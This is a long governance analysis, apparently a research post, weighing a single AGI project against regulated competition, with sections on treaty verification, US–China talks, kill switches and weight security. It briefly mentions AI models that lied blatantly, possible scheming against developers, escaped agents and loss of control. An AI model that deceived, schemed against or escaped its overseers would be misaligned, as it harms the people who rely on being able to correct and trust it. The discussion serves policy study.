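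A more general defence of acting alone rests on historical cases such as Daniel Ellsberg's. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour their advice to conform. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged dissent so heavily that some extra boldness was useful. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their admission.

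These arguments are good reasons to leave most open models alone. A cassava model on a phone is far from the frontier, and a licence that applied only to dangerous capabilities wouldn't cover it. The arguments are much weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because releasing it would be a mistake nobody could correct. For models in between, a regulator could delay publication of the weights instead of banning it, giving defenders time to use the closed version first.

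### How much time would a block buy?

The best open models are about three months behind the best public closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on a broad index of capabilities 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap is probably larger when measured against models that companies have not released.

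Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives average gaps of three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as a closed model released five months earlier.

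An American licence would not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or the French company Mistral, which published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, October 2026). Even blocking an American release can therefore achieve little. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available to download for almost four weeks. Blocking Ergo would have done very little to limit the general capability available to the public, though one model might be more dangerous than the other in some particular way.

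Bostrom and colleagues foresaw this problem. If developers all defer to their national laws, the curse applies to governments instead, and the government with the most favourable view of a release decides for everyone. Only agreements between states could fix that. If five governments each had a 10% chance of wrongly allowing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would allow it would be 41%, the same as for five unregulated companies.

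A delay of a few months is still useful if defenders get the closed model first and work quickly, but they may not have long. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The attacks cost about $1,000 for each of the six releases tested. Software companies that take months to install fixes would waste most of the delay.

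### Would a single project prevent these releases?

A single project would stop a rival American company from publishing a dangerous model, because no rival would be allowed to train one. A licence that requires approval before release can do nearly as well. In the first example, the risk is 1% with a single project and 4.1% with licensing, and a panel of reviewers would remove most of that difference.

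A release rule does not cover testing or internal use, so it could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A single project would also use its models internally, perhaps for longer, since a government can benefit from a powerful model without selling it. Under either arrangement, someone would need to approve internal use as well as release.

Licensing rules wouldn't stop someone from stealing a model's weights. A single project would have fewer sites to guard than five companies, but one successful theft would be enough for the developer to lose control of the model. Employees could also leak the weights for idealistic reasons, as Ellsberg leaked documents, and merging the companies wouldn't make everyone with access agree that the weights should stay secret. If 1,000 people could copy the weights and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding to publish them, the chance of a leak would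 be almost 10%.

A domestic project would be no better than a regulator at stopping foreign releases. In 1979 the American government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb worked. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The order had restrained only one publisher, and even if that publisher had been the only one in the country, a foreign publisher could have printed the information.

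## Can the rules hold across national borders?

International rules on frontier AI could probably work for now, because training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Better algorithms will make training easier to hide by reducing the number of chips it needs. No such rules exist yet. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about incidents, but neither has announced a limit on what its developers may train.

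### What happened with nuclear and biological weapons

Early in 1946, the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could prevent the use of atomic energy in war. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they unanimously concluded that international inspection alone offered no prospect of security, even if countries promised not to build atomic weapons.

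Their main reason was that making fuel for power stations involves much of the same work as making bombs, so a country could get close to a weapon without breaking any rule. They also doubted that inspectors could catch violations. One enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, the work would be too dreary to attract good scientists, and nobody would know how to search for a type of factory they had never heard of. A country that expected its rival to cheat would also have a strong reason to cheat.

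The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed moving dangerous nuclear work from national governments to an international authority, which would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. Countries could still run power stations, but the authority would give them no surplus fuel. Any other uranium plant would then be a clear warning, whatever its owner said it was for.

President Truman adopted the idea, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The plan stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

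The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a country that is behind will not readily accept controls that preserve its rival's lead, and China would be in that position today. The failure does not show that international ownership couldn't have worked, because nobody ever tried it.

Countries adopted a system much closer to the one the consultants had rejected. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons run their own nuclear industries and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today nine do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and that only North Korea has withdrawn.

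The NPT is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, since many never wanted them or relied on an ally's. Inspectors also missed a large secret programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War. They had checked only the sites and materials that Iraq declared, and most experts considered one of its enrichment methods obsolete. This was close to what the consultants had predicted. An inspection system that stops most countries may be good enough for nuclear weapons, but it would not be enough for AI if a single misaligned system could cause a global catastrophe.

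The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Anthrax escaped from one of the programme's sites in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

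In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against efforts to add inspections to the convention because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). AI developers would have similar fears.

Some critics think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a general capability that anyone can use and improve. Others object that AI is software, with no equivalent of uranium. Belfield replies that training depends on huge, expensive equipment, which has fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three.

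The nuclear comparison works fairly well for training and badly for release. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The comparison will get worse for training too, because physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model. Training could come to resemble biological research, which a country can hide in an ordinary building.

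### Three designs for an AI treaty

Belfield's proposal is the closest to the nuclear system and has four institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs in advance, and the runs might eventually need their approval. An International AI Agency would set common standards and audit data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met those standards. The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models, so Belfield does not treat regulation and a single project as strict alternatives.

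*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would regulate the developers, which would keep most foreign inspectors away from company secrets. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate, which would make it harder for members to leave enforcement to others.

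*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks), potentially for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the proposed limit. Smaller runs, down to 10^22 operations, would need approval.

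The proposed treaty would stop everyone from training frontier models, so it is an alternative to both a single project and regulated competition. But its enforcement provisions are unusually detailed, and a treaty that allowed licensed training could use most of them.

| Design | Whom it binds | What it counts | How members look for cheating | What happens to cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International agency and chip agreement | Member states and, through them, the 5 to 10 biggest companies | Training computation and advanced chips | Chip registry, data-centre reports and audits | They lose access to new chips |
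| Certification of countries | Member states, but not their military AI | Whether national rules and enforcement meet common standards | Reviews of each country's regulation | They lose trade in AI products and perhaps in chips |
| Halt on superintelligence | Ideally every state | Training computation, groups of chips and AI research | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then other measures to disrupt the work |

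Trade penalties would work best against small countries. Members would lose little by cutting off trade with a minor violator, but cutting off the United States or China would hurt the members too. The exemption for military AI is an even bigger gap, because a government could move its most dangerous training into the armed forces.

Withholding chips is a better penalty, because chips go out of date quickly and developers need a steady supply of new ones. But Belfield expects the agency would more likely consist of American allies and not include China, whose developers publish the strongest open models.

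The proposed halt includes China, but it would have to deter two nuclear powers from cheating. If sanctions failed, "other measures" could mean sabotage or military force, which neither country could use against the other without risking war.

### Could inspectors find a hidden project?

A chip registry would record who owned each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. But the six companies do not include Huawei, so the registry would miss chips that China makes for itself. It would also miss smuggled chips and those sold before it began. Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips too, because even a small share of the world's supply might be enough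 for a dangerous training run.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Belfield expected the biggest training runs of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Auditors could send puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a declared data centre, and a late answer might mean a chip was busy with an undeclared job. This would protect trade secrets, but the auditors would not learn what the chip was computing.

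Small data centres are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By a rough calculation, they would have to run continuously for two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations, so the limit leaves a reasonable margin today.

That margin would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. To control the same capability, the limit would have to fall below two chips after two years and below one after three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a yearly improvement of about sixfold, which would bring the limit below one chip within two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut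 the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

Inspectors at declared sites could check that developers used only approved training methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. But inspectors might not recognise a new method, especially if its inventors disguised it. The access inspectors need would also let them steal any new method they did recognise.

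Whistleblowers could reveal secret projects that inspections of computers would miss. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so a treaty body could interview many of them. Better algorithms should weaken this method least, because a small hidden project still needs experts. But projects will need fewer experts as AI does more of the research. The Soviet biological weapons programme also ran for well over a decade before the decisive defection, and a researcher in an authoritarian country would take a great risk by speaking to foreigners.

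Methods of finding a hidden project can be combined, so none has to be enough by itself. The following table uses made-up probabilities of finding a project in time and assumes that the methods fail independently.

| Method | Project needs thousands of chips | Project needs a few dozen |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | 50% | 10% |
| Electricity use and satellite images | 40% | 5% |
| Whistleblowers and spies | 30% | 30% |
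| At least one of them | 79% | 40% |

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as large training runs. A treaty that let many developers compete could hardly restrict that research, since developers compete by improving their models. It could require them to keep their most efficient methods secret, but a leak or theft would make every hidden project cheaper.

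### When would the treaty end?

Countries may refuse to sign a treaty if they cannot see a way out of it. None of the agreements that Finke surveys sets specific conditions for ending the agreement altogether. Finke proposes limiting training computation for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions under which the limit could safely be relaxed. If the members could not agree on those conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end the treaty.

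A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. But the clause could also weaken the treaty, because a member could prepare in secret and give notice only when it was ready to race.

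A fixed limit on computation would also become less strict over five years. If training efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10^24 operations would by the end allow a model as capable as one that takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations to train today. Members would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady, which would be harder to negotiate than relaxing it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

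The United States and China have started by discussing AI incidents, which are an easier subject than limits. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped it. CNN revealed this on 18 September, two days before American and Chinese officials met in New York. *What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, links the near miss to the talks, though neither government has done so.

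On 26 September, China and the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). The channel was still only a concept at that point. Wang reports that the two sides disagreed about who would decide whether an incident seriously threatened national security. Unless they agree on this, each government could stay silent about its own failures and demand explanations for the other's.

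In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That phrase could mean anything from shared tests to limits on training. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

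A hotline could keep one country from mistaking another's escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, though it would not limit anyone's models. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. Small steps can lead to bigger ones, but diplomats may not have nine years to agree on limits for AI.

The United States has tightened its controls on chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026), a rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used overseas data centres to get round the limits on imports. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business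 Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Chip controls can slow a rival, but they don't give it a reason to adopt safety rules. Under Belfield's agreement, a country could earn chips by complying. Wang reports that the US trade representative kept chip controls off the agenda for the September talks, so the United States was not offering the concession China might value most.

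On 16 October, China proposed its own controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Beijing could in principle use these controls to stop a Chinese company from publishing dangerous weights, which an American licence cannot do. But the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

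On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The G20 is a promising forum because both the United States and China are members. But it usually produces statements without legal force, so shared principles are more likely than inspections.

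Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Certification would need roughly the opposite order, because an international body cannot certify a country's regulation until that regulation exists.

### Would rivals comply?

People who favour racing often assume that China will race whatever the United States does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this view as a prisoner's dilemma before rejecting it. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

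Verification can change that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely only on the order of these payoffs, but suppose for illustration that the numbers are exact. A country that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices and 2 if its rival finds out in time and races too. If the chance of discovery is d, cheating is worth 4 − 2d on average, so complying is better once d is above 50%. With the made-up detection chances above, a country would risk a hidden project that needed a few dozen chips but not one that needed thousands.

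Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the payoffs that are supposed to make countries race are wrong. They argue that racing raises the risk that a country loses control of its own AI or provokes a preventive war, and that winning may not let it dominate the loser. A country might still have to race if its rival was certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because each country can influence what the other does. If they are right, the two countries are closer to an assurance game, in which each mainly needs to know that the other is holding back.

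The evidence about China's intentions is limited. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but two of its three authors also wrote the paper against racing, so the two papers are not independent opinions. China's leaders could also decide to race if AI gave the United States a military advantage. The Soviet Union's conduct after 1972 is a good reason not to rely on a signed agreement alone.

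China also has reasons to doubt the United States, which withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice moved to leave the Paris climate agreement. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips. A workable treaty would therefore have to let each side check the other's compliance for itself. The treaty would be easier to start while hidden projects still need thousands of chips.

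### Would one project make this easier?

A single Western project would still have to race China, but Hadshar and Davidson describe in their Forethought note how it might gain a bigger lead. Pooling American computing power could speed the project up early and let it slow down later.

Suppose American developers are 24 months from AGI and Chinese developers are 31 months away (invented figures). If merging the American developers cuts their time to 20 months, the lead grows from 7 months to 11. But if China merges its own developers in response and cuts their time to 26 months, the lead shrinks to 6 months. Both countries would then reach AGI sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

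The American project might also find it harder to use any lead it had. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would struggle to explain a pause. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Attempts to steal the model's weights could also start earlier, before the project had built up its defences.

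A national project would have an advantage in treaty talks because foreign inspectors would have one American developer to watch instead of several, and the government could make commitments on the project's behalf. But the project would probably be secret and have military uses, so the government would be less willing to let inspectors in.

A global project would end the race between countries if all of them joined and complied. Verifying their compliance would require the same chip tracking, searches for hidden data centres and whistleblower protection as a treaty covering regulated developers. The project's discoveries could also leak and make a hidden rival cheaper to build.

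A single global project would make violations easier to recognise, as the consultants hoped in 1946. Any frontier training outside the project would break the rules, so inspectors who found a large unexplained group of chips would not have to work out what its owner intended. A licensing treaty could achieve much of this by registering every permitted site and treating any other large site as a violation. Inspectors would still have to check how developers behaved at the registered sites, but someone would have to check behaviour inside a global project too.

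## What could a single project do that a regulator could not?

A single project could pool developers' secrets, staff and computing power for safety research, which a regulator could do only in part. Its other advantages over strong regulation are smaller. A regulator with enough power could hold back several leading developers for almost as long as a single project could wait, stop a dangerous model about as quickly, and perhaps protect model weights nearly as well, but no American regulator has the necessary powers today.

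### How much time would a merger buy?

Suppose two American developers lead the world, one a month ahead of the other, and a foreign developer is six months behind the leader. The leader can spend one month on extra safety work before its American rival overtakes it. If the two merge, they can spend six months on it before the foreign developer catches up.

MacAskill would save much of such a lead for the period after AI systems have learned to do research. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he expects far more labour to be available for safety work by then. He thinks developers could control or pay systems that are only about as capable as people, even if the systems are not perfectly aligned. A company with a one-month lead would have little time to use that labour.

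A rule that delayed both American developers could gain almost as much time as a merger. If each had to spend five months on safety after reaching a certain level of capability, the leader would resume after five months and its rival a month later, just as the foreign developer reached that level. Each would have one month less for safety than a merger allows, but the leader would keep its head start, so it would have less reason to oppose the rule.

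Inspectors would have to enforce the rule quickly, because if the second developer secretly kept training, it would overtake the leader after a month. But a merger would take time too. If combining the two companies' staff, code and data centres delayed them by four months, only two months of the lead would remain, though pooled computing power might recover some of the lost time.

OpenAI's proposed common limits are one way to write such a rule. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but the company has not said where the first limit should be. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

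In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures prefers that outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% existential risk per company per month. A single project at that limit would run a 21% risk over two years, and five companies with independent risks would together run a 70% risk. A regulator could divide one monthly allowance of 1% among the five companies, but nobody can yet measure a risk of 0.2% a month, which would be each company's share. AI Futures accepts that a risk limit would need more preparation and might be difficult to enforce competently.

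Companies could also limit how fast they develop AI. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company commit not to advance faster than it safely can, unless it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A law that bound every American developer would make that exception unnecessary for American competitors, but neither a law nor an American merger would remove the need for it with foreign ones.

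MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since first proposing one. He now thinks it more likely that AI-driven progress in software will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If he is right, a few extra months matter less, whether they come from a single project or a regulator.

### Who should hold the off switch?

Regulation could fail if AI research becomes much faster than government. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The Straits Times reports that, according to Amodei, AI models cannot yet build their successors without human help but could soon do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. Developers might then have days to make decisions that now take months.

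Slow officials are less of a problem if developers have to wait by default, as they would under Amodei's proposed speed limit. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, a company could complete at most 26 generations of models a year, however fast its research became. With the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, it could complete four to six. The 14-day wait would add little to a four-month development cycle, but it would triple the length of a one-week cycle.

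Fourteen days may be too short for evaluators to learn much about a model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing to 85 when the driver should stop.

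Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, suggested a different rule, under which the company with the best model would not use it for frontier research but everyone else could. Howard, who does not want to slow recursive self-improvement, argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. That seems wrong, because a close rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would also shrink the leading company's advantage, leaving it less time for safety work.

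A waiting period does not help when a model misbehaves during training or testing, because someone has to stop it at once. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. Making that decision could take much longer. The director of a single project would have to interpret the same alerts, so merging the companies would not make stopping a model much faster.

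A regulator could require every developer to install such a switch. Engineers, security staff and embedded evaluators should probably all be able to stop a job, but restarting it after a serious alert should require outside approval. Officials in Washington should not have sole control, because they would see the evidence late and might not understand it, and neither should the developer, because it loses money whenever its models stop. This arrangement would cause false alarms, but if they stopped a company's models for 12 hours a month, it would lose less than 2% of its working time.

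Governments can pass on urgent warnings quickly when they prepare for it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a 1959 system for sending critical intelligence to top American officials. In its first year, it cut the time this intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI regulator could act on a warning the same day if the law had already given it the power to extend a pause, but it might be too late if it first needed a court order.

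### Would safety researchers achieve more together?

The best argument for a single project is that it could pool research. Many safety methods depend on details of how a company trains its models, which it keeps from its rivals. A critic in the forum discussion of the Forethought note pointed out that companies had mostly published safety research with no direct use in their products, such as studies of models' inner workings. A single project would have no domestic competitors to hide its methods from.

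A single project could also run larger experiments. Suppose five developers each spent $1 billion a year on computing power for safety research. None of them could afford a $3 billion experiment on that budget, but a merged project could, with $2 billion left over. It could also avoid running the same experiment five times, though repeating an experiment independently is sometimes the only way to discover that the first result was wrong.

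A regulator could get some of these benefits by charging developers a levy to fund a joint safety laboratory. The law could give the laboratory's staff access to every frontier model. They could run the same large experiment with the same $5 billion.

But the laboratory would struggle to get the companies' secrets and best people. Its researchers might later take what they had learned to a rival, so companies would tell them as little as the law allowed. The director of a single project could move hundreds of engineers from building models to making them safe. A regulator could require a company to spend more on safety, but could not easily make it assign its best engineers to the work.

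Pooling every company's training methods would also make the project better at building powerful models. This would improve safety only if the director used the time saved to slow down later.

### Are the weights safer in one place?

The critic thinks several projects would be easier to steal from than one. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If they had to divide their efforts among three projects, their chance of success against each might fall to 33%, but their chance of stealing from at least one would be 70%. Each of the three would have to reduce its risk to about 21% to match the single project's overall risk.

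Companies also differ in how well they protect themselves, and thieves can choose the weakest. If the risks at three companies were 10%, 20% and 60%, the chance of at least one theft would be 71%. A security standard that brought the worst company down to 20% would reduce the total to 42%, which is better than the single project in the critic's example. (All these probabilities are invented.)

Companies may not be able to reach such a standard alone. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, it may be impossible to keep determined states from stealing weights. But the government could help more than one company. In its reply to another reader, Forethought expected the government could protect two to five projects to the fourth level of RAND's five-level security scale, and perhaps to the fifth. Hadshar and Davidson admit they are not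 security experts.

Anthropic's recent experience suggests that companies still have much to do. The company moved staff to security and monitoring during its delay in training, and The Straits Times reports that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is little indication of how serious the issues were, but it is good evidence that a few extra weeks can be useful.

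A single project would have more resources for defence, but it would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson add in their Forethought note that a very large project could have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. They imagine a project with 1,000 employees replacing three companies with 100 each. At the one-in-10,000 risk per person in the earlier example, the chance of a leak would rise from 3% to almost 10%.

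The Manhattan Project had state security and still lost its most important secrets. The US Army censored the mail at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, and limited what most workers knew. But in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist also at Los Alamos, independently gave the Soviets secrets. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design, and historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

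The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against American politicians than against Soviet spies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Harry Truman did not know about it as vice president. Several competing bomb projects might have leaked even more. But Fuchs and Hall both had legitimate access to the secrets they gave away, and merging AI companies would not remove the risk of leaks by insiders.

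### What might a single project look like?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a project under the direct control of the US government:

- Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Staff can raise objections anonymously through a representative.
- Engineers and leaders can both call an emergency pause, and the project must make a case that it is safe before it passes each checkpoint.
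- A board of technical experts has legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models.
- Internal auditors examine how managers handle risk, while a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of weights.
- A research programme develops ways to verify international agreements.
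- A plan for automated research limits what AI systems may do and requires closer supervision as they speed up the work.

Most of these features would also work as conditions of a private developer's licence. The board would be much like a regulator inside the project, so even a carefully designed single project would still need a regulator.

MacAskill's allied project would contract one or more companies to build AGI and pay for much larger training runs than the companies do now. It would divide the encrypted weights among the founding countries, for example with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key so that nobody can rebuild it without enough of the pieces. This would protect stored weights well but a model in use much less, because the computers running it have to decrypt the weights.

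The project would place half its computing power outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. This arrangement would make it easier to stop a dangerous model, though one nervous government might also stop a safe one. MacAskill suggests that the United States might accept the arrangement more readily if each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips.

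MacAskill's monopoly would also depend on keeping its compute threshold up to date. His draft treaty requires the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations. As algorithms improved, outsiders could build equally capable models below that threshold, so the draft lets the project change the threshold.

Bostrom would instead let people around the world buy shares in the companies building AGI. In one version, a single public corporation buys up its competitors and the government helps it gain a big lead. Another version keeps several companies and is close to the present arrangement. Bostrom takes no position on which is better. He hopes rival countries will be somewhat less willing to race if they own part of the winner, and suggests letting any one country own up to perhaps 20%.

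In both of Bostrom's versions, the host government could ban unsafe products or halt development until a company met its standards. It would also promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes that amounted to confiscation. Shareholders might claim that a long safety pause broke the spirit of that promise, so legislators should state clearly in the law that the promise does not limit safety rules.

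If one project did the pre-training and safety testing, and private companies adapted and sold its models, the race to pre-train larger models would end, but the companies would still race to improve the models afterwards. A regulator would therefore still have to supervise them. If the project gave each of five companies a copy of the weights, thieves would have six targets, including the project itself. Making the companies work on the project's own computers would be safer.

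### What would a single project lose?

Competitors often have the expertise and the motive to expose a developer's mistakes. Davidson argued on the forum that closing all but one of the top five laboratories would reduce the chance of finding convincing evidence of whether AI systems scheme (secretly work against their developers). Such evidence could persuade every company and regulator to take more care.

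Customers are a weaker check. The critic observed that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that many people, including the critic, used them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson agreed this was discouraging, but doubted a typical government project would do much better. Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

A single project could also commit too heavily to one approach. Another reader argued that this happened in fusion research, where governments spent most of their money on tokamaks (reactors that confine hot gas with magnets) and neglected other designs for about half a century. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so concentration may not have caused the slow progress. The example is weak evidence, but the danger is plausible for AI alignment because nobody knows which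 methods will work. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach its own team for this reason, though the project's leaders would still decide how much computing power each team received.

Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative. One reader thought it would slow progress enormously and considered this its most important effect. But bureaucracy is a poor way to slow progress, because it delays safety research too. A regulator could instead impose a waiting period on only the dangerous work.

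### What could governments centralise anyway?

Governments could centralise several functions and still let different companies train models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring developers to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. That body could also set delays for all American developers at once, giving them time for safety work. A joint laboratory could carry out research too expensive for any one company, and an emergency office could receive alerts from every developer and warn the others.

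A government security service could vet staff, test companies' defences and run secure data centres for several developers. However, a single flaw in a shared system might expose every company's weights. Suppose three companies each face a 20% risk of theft. With separate defences, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 49%. If they share a system and any theft takes all three models, the chance is 20%. Since the models would probably have similar abilities, losing three would not be three times as bad as losing one, and the shared system would be worth the risk.

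## Does strict regulation concentrate power as much as a single project?

Strict regulation concentrates less power than a single project, because an official who can forbid a model doesn't control one. The difference shrinks when the law lets that official choose whom to refuse and why. This danger already arose in 2026, when the US government restricted or steered several AI models without clear legal limits.

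### Is a veto the same as control?

The critic who answered Hadshar and Davidson on the forum thinks that rules strong enough to work would amount to centralisation. The companies would keep their names and shareholders, but one authority would make the most important choices: who may train which models, when and by what methods.

Davidson replied that the best versions of a world with several developers would include such rules, but would still differ from a world where one project has sole control of an immensely powerful technology. A regulator could keep every new model off the market without having a model of its own to use against anyone.

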